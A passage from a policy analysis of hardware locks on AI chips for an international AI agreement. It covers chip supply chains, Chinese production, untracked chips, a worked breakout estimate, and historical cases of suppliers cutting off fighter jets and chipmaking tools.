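Even an unbreakable lock only stops a state from using the chips that have it. The state can still train on chips it has kept outside the agreement's monitoring, or on new ones from its own factories. If a lock makes a chip permanently useless, the state at most loses the chip's value and the work it would have done until a replacement arrives.

The maximum financial cost is not very high for a large country. At around $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion. The wait is probably a bigger obstacle, because the remaining parties would presumably refuse to sell chips and the state would have to make its own. It would not need new data centres, though, because technicians could replace the locked chips in their existing buildings, which already have power and cooling.

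### Who controls each step

Making an AI chip requires a circuit design, machines to print the design, a factory to make the processor, fast memory, and packaging that joins the processor to the memory. Very few firms can supply any of these at the highest level, as *How to Catch a GPU* and the MIRI Technical Governance Team point out.

| Step | What it involves | Who dominates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
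| Design | Planning the circuit | American companies, mostly Nvidia |
| Lithography | Printing the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the machines |
| Fabrication | Turning silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
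| Packaging | Joining processor and memory in one unit | TSMC |

A surplus at one production step cannot make up for a shortage at another. A state with plenty of processors but no fast memory cannot finish its AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie note that no state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders. They suggest that governments could keep it that way by spreading the steps so that no single state or bloc can make the chips alone. A state that left the agreement would then lose both its locked chips and the means of replacing them. China, however, is currently working towards making its own. Ansari warns that the period in which a few firms dominate chipmaking is ending, and may last only about as long as engineers need to develop and deploy the locks. If so, the locks could become widespread just as home production makes them less useful.

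### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese company SMIC makes most of the processors. Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they use an older type of lithography. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* gives a reported yield (the share of chips that work) of 20 to 40 per cent for SMIC's process, compared with more than 80 per cent for competitive production. The SMIC range is rough and may be out of date.

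Even with such yields, processors are probably not the main shortage. SemiAnalysis' 2025 forecast, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and assumed that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 a month. A wafer has room for about 75 processors of 700 square millimetres, the likely size of one SMIC-made Ascend. At a yield of 20 to 40 per cent, 20,000 wafers would provide 300,000 to 600,000 working processors a month. This is well below the "millions" a month that SemiAnalysis mentions, but still several million a year.

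Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory to make that many chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei would then be limited by its weaker chips, which would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

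Chip counts make Chinese production look stronger. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*), though analysts at JP Morgan expected 300,000 to 350,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts the total for all Chinese makers at 1.65 million.

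The performance of each chip and the origin of its parts help reconcile these figures with 1 to 4 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. American-designed chips are now well ahead of the H100. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 was also not fully Chinese. The Decoder reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, despite export controls.

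Sources also disagree about Huawei's newer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and Nvidia's later H200, but says that nobody can verify one of the comparisons behind its reputation, because the older Nvidia chips do not support the number format used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts usually calculate H100-equivalents from peak speed. This method overstates the performance of a chip whose memory cannot keep up with its processor.

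Huawei's own claims allow a rough check. The company says it has deployed over 1,000 "super-nodes" of Ascend 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 processors, like the system Tom's Hardware describes, they contain about 384,000 chips. That would be roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed, or 230,000 using DeepSeek's figure of 60 per cent of an H100 per chip. The total covers all deployments so far, not one year's production, and some of the processors may have come from TSMC.

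Other signs point to scarcity. Huawei has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components, Inc. Russia reports. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but leading Chinese labs still depend largely on Nvidia for training (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). China has not rushed to fill the gap with imports either. The United States approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese firms in May 2026, but according to Forkast the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them.

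### The United States, and states without advanced factories

The United States has a much larger supply of chips but does not control all of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping TPUs at a rate of 8 million H100-equivalents a year, and Nvidia's shipments add to that. But TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the lithography machines come from the Netherlands. If the United States left an agreement and its allies kept supplying it, the locks on its existing chips would delay it very little. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all refused to supply it, it would have to rebuild much of the supply chain at home.

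Most countries have no advanced chip factories, so for them the ceiling is very high. A state with 5,000 unmonitored H100s and no production would need almost eight years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the MIRI team notes that its chips would be breaking down in the meantime. The team also thinks that no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the agreement. That seems right for most states, but it would not apply if China or the United States left.

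A state without chip factories could still try to buy or rent chips. China would be the obvious seller if it were outside the agreement. For now, Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it cannot meet demand at home, though some countries with urgent needs may get limited quantities (Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). The state could also train on rented chips in someone else's data centre. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements and verification compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only MIRI's would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without such a restriction, a departing state could lose its own chips and rent others the same week, unless monitoring in the host country detected the training run.

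### Chips that nobody has located

*How to Catch a GPU* (Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, July 2026) uses Epoch AI's records to show how incomplete public knowledge of chip ownership is. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

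The location of a chip may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified sites that house only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

Large sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large coolers that look odd on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The coolers on a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

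Electricity records have the same problem. A steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and a load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the study did not involve anyone trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

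Besides undeclared sites, a state could build up an unmonitored stock in several ways:

- **Smuggling.** Chips can disappear between the factory and the data centre. This gets easier as the number a state needs falls.
- **False losses.** Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as lost and keeps them. If it did this with 1 per cent of a million chips each year, it would gain 10,000 a year. Refusing to renew the licences of missing chips would solve the problem for locked chips but not for older ones.
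- **Parts.** Huawei's stockpile of TSMC processors would not have appeared in a count of finished AI chips. Stockpiled memory would not appear either.

Aarne and Petrie are fairly optimistic about a census of existing chips, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in large data centres. They admit that governments might make companies falsify their records, and that nobody could rule out a secret government site. They think the uncounted chips could be few enough to be comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming graphics cards, which they would probably exempt.

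That may be good enough while a state is a member, because scattered chips are awkward to train on and a large cluster might be detected. After an open withdrawal, the state no longer needs to hide its chips, so it can bring them together in one of its declared data centres or openly requisition graphics cards.

### A breakout with locked chips

An example shows the effect of hidden chips and domestic chip production. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real country.

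- The state has 1 million locked H100-equivalents.
- It has another 50,000 that are unmonitored and carry no locks.
- Its factories make 200,000 unlocked H100-equivalents a year, or about 548 a day.
- The forbidden training run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

If Nvidia made 20 million H100-equivalents a year, a round number chosen only for scale, an output of 200,000 would be 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

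One chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run requires about 14.5 million chip-days. If the state starts with *S* usable chips and adds *p* a day, it finishes after *t* days, where

*St* + *pt*² ÷ 2 = 14.5 million.

If the state's engineers break all the locks on the first day, *S* is 1.05 million and the run takes about two weeks. If the locks hold, *S* is 50,000 and the run takes about 156 days. By then the factories have added about 85,000 chips, and the hidden stock has done slightly more than half the computation.

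So in this example the ceiling is 156 days. A lock that takes ten years to defeat delays the run no more than one that takes six months, because either way the state finishes without the locked chips. The locks would still be worth having, since they lengthen the breakout about elevenfold.

The delay also depends on the locks taking effect immediately. If the state had a month left on bare licences, which do not restrict the type of work, it could finish the run on its locked chips in about two weeks.

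Some of the equation's assumptions favor the state: that new chips join the run immediately, that none fail, and that home-made chips work together as well as Nvidia's. Huawei's large system uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, so the existing buildings might not have enough electricity for a full set of replacements.

The length of the run depends heavily on how many chips are hidden. With 10,000 hidden chips instead of 50,000, the run would take about 212 days. With 100,000 it would take 111 days, and with 500,000, half of the million or so that may be unaccounted for worldwide, it would take 28.

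The 50,000 hidden chips alone could complete a run at the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

### When the lock stops mattering

The table varies only the number of unlocked chips the state makes. The last column applies if better training methods have cut the required computing to a third.

| Unlocked chips made per year | Days to finish, locks hold | Days to finish with a third of the computing |
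| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 289 | 96 |
| 200,000 | 156 | 70 |
| 1 million | 86 | 44 |
| 2 million | 64 | 34 |
| 5 million | 42 | 23 |
| 8 million | 34 | 19 |

The locks always delay the run, by about three weeks even if the state makes 8 million unlocked chips a year, compared with freeing everything on the first day. But a delay helps the remaining parties only if it gives them enough time to respond. If they needed 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out, the locks would stop protecting them once the state made about 2.3 million unlocked chips a year.

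If the run needed a third of the computing, the locks would stop protecting them at about 370,000 a year. Better algorithms therefore weaken the locks' protection, as new factories do, and a state can acquire such algorithms without building anything. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster hardware and training methods that need less communication between chips would let the same run fit into smaller sites, which are harder to find.

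Aarne and Petrie answer the general worry about efficiency by arguing that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the largest developers stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones. They conclude that it is probably enough for an agreement to govern the moving frontier. This argument is reasonable for an agreement that lets the frontier move, but it does not apply to one that halts large training runs, because members who comply would have more chips than the departing state but no permission to use them to train a better model.

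Home production may also grow quickly without gaining on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A state that made 200,000 H100-equivalents a year and only kept pace with that growth would reach 2.3 million in a little under three years. An agreement that capped chip production would slow this growth, but only if it covered the state's factories.

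### Why the agreement has to reach the factories

Locks on existing chips do not stop a state from making unlocked ones, so the agreement would also have to control new production. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its place in a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory where this is impossible. They consider this easier than finding hidden sites. So few factories make the necessary parts that inspectors could watch them all, and a factory able to make frontier chips would today be too large and complex to build in secret.

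In the worked example, stopping production also slows the run more than finding hidden chips does. The run would take 230 days if inspectors found all 50,000 hidden chips but production continued, and 289 days if the factories stopped but the hidden chips remained. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into chip factories, and only two would cap production and control exports of chipmaking equipment.

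Aarne and Petrie propose registering factories and some of the machines inside them, with random inspections to check that the production lines are not making unregistered AI chips. Inspections could not stop a departing state from openly switching to unlocked chips, but they argue that the switch would be gradual and give the other states time to react.

How gradual it is depends on what the factories are doing when the state leaves. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC takes about six months to turn a new wafer into completed chips, and that packaging and assembly take two more, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. If the lock is part of the processor, the state has to start again with new wafers after leaving, and the first unlocked chips arrive eight months later. The run in the example then takes about 280 days instead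 of 156. For a state that makes 2 million chips a year, starting again raises the time from 64 days to roughly 260.

If workers add the lock during final assembly, the state can leave it off. It then has to wait only the two months for packaging, and the run takes about 193 days. This is another reason, besides protection against tampering, to build locks into the processor. Doing so would work only if inspectors made sure that the state had not prepared an unlocked design and started making it before leaving the agreement. A state could also lose time if foreign suppliers stopped servicing its chipmaking machines.

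An agreement without control over factories would give the other parties much less warning. Under a 12-month notice period like MIRI's, a state could store a year's output of unlocked chips before its withdrawal took effect. It would then leave with 250,000 usable chips instead of 50,000, and could finish the run about 55 days after leaving.

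## What exported weapons and chipmaking tools show about supplier control

Nobody has yet disabled a country's AI chips by refusing to renew their licences. But suppliers have cut off support to users of other complicated machines, including fighter aircraft and chipmaking tools. Those cases give some idea of how long equipment keeps working without its maker's help, and what its owner does in the meantime.

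A supplier can keep control of a machine after selling it by building in a remote off-switch, by cutting off the software and data the machine needs to work well, or by refusing to provide spare parts and the technicians who fit them. In the cases below, suppliers used only the last two methods, though off-switches attract most of the public attention.

### The F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that had 19 foreign partners and customers as of March 2025. That month the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine, and rumours spread that Washington could also disable its allies' aircraft, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s*. Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence department said they knew of no such ability. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said "there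 is no kill switch", as quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. All of them had reason to reassure the public, but *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, from the defence news site TWZ, also found no evidence of a switch.

They argued that the United States does not need one. Before each mission, a computer network loads the F-35 with data on enemy air defences, which the aircraft uses to plot a route where radar is least likely to detect it. American facilities process this data for most foreign users, and US policy forbids those users to test it independently outside the continental United States. Many of the electronic components are sealed, and the owner has to send them back to designated facilities for repair. Even the US Air Force, with full support, often has too few spare parts to keep its F-35s available.

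Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS said in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) that an F-35 without software updates could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down, and that it would be difficult to keep flying for long without American parts and maintainers. She expected a cut-off to hobble the fleet "quickly" but did not say whether that meant weeks or months. No F-35 operator has had this support cut off, so her prediction is untested.

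Turkey, which is sometimes given as an example of supplier control, lost access to the F-35 before it had a fleet. In 2019 the United States and its partners removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because it had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of aircraft and parts it had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. The country went ahead with its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, and first flew a prototype in 2024. By then it still had no F-35s and was negotiating to rejoin the programme.

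Israel avoided most of this dependence by negotiating terms before it bought its F-35s. According to TWZ, Israel is the only operator allowed to fly the jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Britain asked for a laboratory to reprogram its own F-35s, but the United States refused in 2009.

### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

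The suspension that started the F-35 rumours was short. The United States stopped arms deliveries on 3 March 2025 and intelligence sharing by 5 March. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, it agreed to restore both.

Ukraine felt the loss of intelligence first, because information about an enemy's movements goes out of date within hours or days. It also lost access to some commercial satellite images it had received through a US government programme. France said it was still providing intelligence, which replaced part of what Ukraine had lost. The arms suspension had a less immediate effect, since Ukrainian forces could keep firing the ammunition they already had.

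It is hard to measure how much fighting ability Ukraine lost that week. Russian forces retook most of the Ukrainian-held land in Russia's Kursk region at about the same time, but they had been pressing there before the suspension. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a supplier can reverse its decision. Nothing had been destroyed, so deliveries and intelligence sharing could resume as soon as the two governments agreed.

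### Iran's F-14s

Iran's F-14 fighters are the longest test of what happens when a supplier withholds parts. The United States delivered 79 of them before the 1979 revolution and stopped supporting them afterward. Iran badly needed the aircraft during its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988.

Iranian technicians took parts from grounded F-14s to repair others, learned to make some parts themselves, and obtained more through smugglers. Estimates of how many could fly at any one time during the war range from a handful to several dozen. The United States was still trying to cut off the supply of parts almost 30 years after the revolution. When the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon shredded many of them, and in 2008 Congress banned the sale of their parts. Some of Iran's F-14s were still in service in the 2020s.

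The embargo grounded much of the fleet, but the rest kept flying for over four decades. A government that needs only part of its equipment can strip the rest for parts, which is easiest when it owns many identical machines.

### The off-switch on ASML's machines

The best-documented claim of a real off-switch concerns ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that ASML and its largest customer, TSMC, could disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. According to the article, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, through the same channel it uses to update the machines. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. There is no public record of anyone using the switch.

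An invader could presumably cut the factory's connections before ASML sent the command. The machines still might not run for long, because the same sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. An invader would also need the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, who do some of the routine maintenance. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had already warned in a CNN interview that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

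The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported in July 2026 that ASML also monitors its EUV machines online and says it knows the location of all 340 it has made, including 26 no longer in use. Still, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one might have reached China. ASML called this impossible, and the United States has published no evidence for it. Governments are likely to disagree far more about a register of 20 million AI chips than about the whereabouts of 340 machines the size of a bus.

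### Chinese factories after October 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and services to China. The South China Morning Post reported that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, stopped supplying and servicing its Chinese customers. One affected factory belonged to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips.

YMTC expected the rules and, in the weeks before them, tried to buy all the tools and spare parts it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, though nobody confirmed how much it obtained. It then asked Chinese firms to make replacements for parts that wear out in Lam's machines, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold a silicon wafer in place. It also traced the origin of its factory equipment down to the screws and nuts and scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, according to KrASIA's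 *US-China tech war*.

Two years later YMTC was still in business, and its newest storage chips rivalled those of the market leaders. Bloomberg's *YMTC Refines Chip Tech With Chinese Tools, TechInsights Says* (2024) reported that the company was using Chinese machines for more of its production but still needed equipment from ASML and Lam. The change probably reduced quality somewhat. These chips stack memory cells in layers, and one new YMTC chip had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version. The analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* attributed the reduction to defects caused by the Chinese equipment, while YMTC denied that it was connected to the yield of particular tools.

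The loss of servicing seems to have hurt YMTC's growth more than its existing output. 3DTested, relaying analysis by the research firm TechInsights, says that foreign toolmakers completely stopped servicing YMTC's Wuhan site. YMTC's research engineers then had to adjust the production machines themselves, which delayed mass production of new products.

China's makers of advanced processors have not been fully cut off, because only American toolmakers had to leave. In 2024 ASML's chief executive said his company could still service restricted machines in China as long as it used no American content, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron were still servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories in 2026. McGuire (2025), testifying before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that such help from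 allied countries allowed China to maintain its existing advanced tools.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to end that help. It mainly targets deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method that Chinese factories use.

The original bill, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would ban exports of the more capable "immersion" DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict parts and servicing for machines already installed at five named Chinese firms, including SMIC, Huawei and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to their companies on the ground that the machines contain American technology.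 By December the period for allies had become eight months, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

The servicing provisions also became weaker. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that ASML and similar firms would need American permission to service restricted tools. An earlier version of the bill would have banned such servicing. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill was due to go into the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. If it becomes law in this form, Washington could still allow foreign firms to service tools in Chinese factories.

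Experts disagree about what a complete servicing ban would do. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some think it would make all of China's advanced lithography and etching tools inoperable within a year, since ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the factories to calibrate the tools and replace worn parts. But most of those staff are locally hired Chinese engineers, who could do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace than the staff. A DUV machine periodically needs a new laser, usually from an ASML subsidiary or a Japanese firm, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop those deliveries or whether a Chinese laser would be good enough.

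A servicing ban might help China build its own machines. An anonymous lithography specialist argues that Chinese firms could learn a great deal from maintaining ASML's tools themselves, which Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* describes as plausible. He also predicts, according to Hindustan Times, that a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. While ASML services the tools, its engineers are present and the customer has less reason to experiment.

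### Stockpiling and changing suppliers

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while governments were still debating the restrictions. They imported an estimated 343 immersion DUV machines between 2012 and early 2026, about 179 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to a Washington research group cited in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. ASML's published accounts are consistent with very large Chinese purchases but cannot confirm the exact numbers, and nobody outside China knows how many of the machines are running. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found a similar rise across the five largest toolmakers, with which China spent $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Some of this was ordinary expansion, but the prospect of a ban gave every buyer a reason to order early.

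Domestic suppliers have gained market share more slowly. CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* cites a Bernstein Research estimate that China made 16 per cent of its own chipmaking equipment in 2024 and 21 per cent in 2025. Growth was fastest in some categories that American firms used to supply. A state-backed Shanghai company was also reported to be building about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Analysts were cautious about that report, partly because earlier ones had been false and partly because a machine that works once may not be able to run all day for a year.

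Buyers of the F-35 had even fewer alternatives. After the events of March 2025, Canada and Portugal said they were reconsidering their plans to buy it, but Canada did not cancel its contract and Portugal had not yet committed to a fighter. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thought Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. If nobody else sells anything as good, a supplier can apparently damage its customers' trust in a few days and still keep most of them for years.

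### Why AI chips would decay more slowly

The F-35 and the EUV machine depend on their makers because they wear out and need constant adjustment. An AI chip has no moving parts, and its owner can usually replace a failed board without the manufacturer's help. A manufacturer's refusal to supply parts would therefore take a long time to have much effect.

Meta's training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, which gives a rough upper limit on how fast chips fail. If each interruption had permanently destroyed a chip, a very pessimistic assumption, the cluster would have lost about 3 per cent of its chips in that time, or somewhat under 20 per cent in a year. At that rate, a state that started with 100,000 chips and could buy no replacements would still have about 80,000 a year later, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days instead of 23. The real loss would be smaller, because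 technicians can fix many faults by restarting a machine or changing a cable. The state could also strip broken servers for parts, as Iran did with its aircraft.

Refusing software would probably do even less. A fighter's mission data has to be updated when an enemy moves its radars, but the software that trained a model last year will still train one this year. The state would miss improvements and security fixes, but if it had kept copies of the software, its chips would run as before.

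| What the supplier does | Effect in the cases above | Likely effect on AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a shutdown command | No recorded use | Immediate, unless the owner has disconnected the chips |
| Withholds software and data | Lost intelligence within days in Ukraine; greater danger for F-35s, if it happened | Small, if the owner has kept copies |
| Withholds parts and servicing | Years of decline for Iran's F-14s; slower growth at YMTC | Under a fifth of chips lost in the first year |
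| Stops renewing licences | No example | Chips slow down or stop when the licence ends |

A licence that lasts a day or a week would thus disable working chips far faster than an embargo disabled any of these aircraft or machines. In both cases the supplier only has to stop providing something, but a locked chip's need for it is artificial. An F-35 needs spare parts because of how it is built, and an owner who loses the supplier has to find another way of making them. An EUV machine would likewise still need ASML's parts after someone had removed its off-switch. A locked chip needs a signature only because a circuit or piece of firmware was added to require one, so if the state's engineers defeat the lock, the chip works normally and needs nothing more from abroad.

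### What a designer of locks could learn

The stockpiling is probably the most useful lesson for an AI agreement. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add locks to all leading chip designs, and buyers would know about the plan for most of that time. YMTC tried to stock up in a few weeks, and China's chipmakers bought more than half of their immersion DUV machines in two years. A government that expected locks could likewise stockpile unlocked AI chips, which would last longer in storage than most machine tools and need less upkeep. To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit or register sales of unlocked chips before the first locked ones were ready.

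Chinese factories also coped because some suppliers stayed. ASML remained when Lam left, and four years later Washington was still trying to bring its allies into line. Part of the reason is money. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk. It also reports that China has adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. An approver that declined to sign a licence would not directly lose a sale, so it might find refusal easier than ASML does. But a chip company that held the keys and had customers in the departing state would be under the same pressure as ASML. That is a reason to give the keys to governments instead, though they would still have to refuse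 together.

Local engineers pose less of a risk to chip locks than to control over lithography machines. Engineers who service ASML machines can take their skills to a new employer. Issuing a licence for a locked chip requires a secret key, which the chipmaker's local staff would not know. But they might know of weaknesses in the firmware, which could shorten the search for a way around the lock.

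Israel's arrangement suggests that a buyer with enough influence can negotiate in advance to avoid depending on the supplier. In an agreement between great powers, the states with the most influence are also best able to train a dangerous model. If they obtained their own signing keys or firmware, as Israel obtained its own software, the locks would constrain mainly the smaller members.

These cases are least useful for judging how well hardware locks would work against the United States. It cut off Ukraine and Iran, led Turkey's removal from the F-35 program and wrote the rules that made Lam leave China, but nobody has withheld an essential American-designed machine from the United States. If it left an agreement, the remaining parties would be trying to lock chips whose designers and firmware-signing keys were mostly in the United States.

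## Why states object to chips that others can switch off

A lock controlled from abroad will exist only if the states it binds agree to install it. Governments have already objected to weaker measures. China questioned Nvidia over an off-switch that may not exist, and European officials were alarmed when Washington briefly cut off access to two AI models. Almost all such complaints are about a single supplier acting alone, usually the United States, so it is hard to judge how strongly states would object to a lock they had agreed to by treaty.

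### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a reduced-performance chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location and remote shutdown was already mature. It based the summons on Chinese laws protecting networks and data, so it was treating the matter as one of espionage and security, not trade.

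Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that the summons followed international practice. But the timing suggests that security may not have been the only motive. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

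There is still no public proof that chips have an off-switch. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knows of no widely documented case of a chip company admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

The suspicion about tracking has proved better founded. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Tracking can't disable a chip, but a government could still object to it because other states would want to know the location and workload of its military data centres.

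### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia followed its denial with a longer statement in August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, the company lists uses of its processors, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and argues that a hardwired switch would be a "permanent flaw beyond user control". Anyone who found the flaw could exploit it, whatever the government that ordered the switch had intended.

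NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and NVIDIA says that the mere existence of the government's access undermined users' confidence. The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip's keys let officials read messages and a licensing key does not. But it is a good comparison on trust, because foreign buyers had no reason to rely on a chip when the US government held all the keys.

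An AI agreement would lock data-centre accelerators, so it would put fewer uses at risk than NVIDIA lists. A scanner with its own processor would keep working, but a hospital that sent its images to an AI model in a locked data centre could lose access to the model.

The statement also distinguishes hardwired switches from optional software that users control, and Nvidia supports the latter. That distinction has since become less clear, because Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, CBS News reported.

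### Europe loses two models

Until June 2026, Europeans had mostly discussed being switched off as a hypothetical. That month, the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

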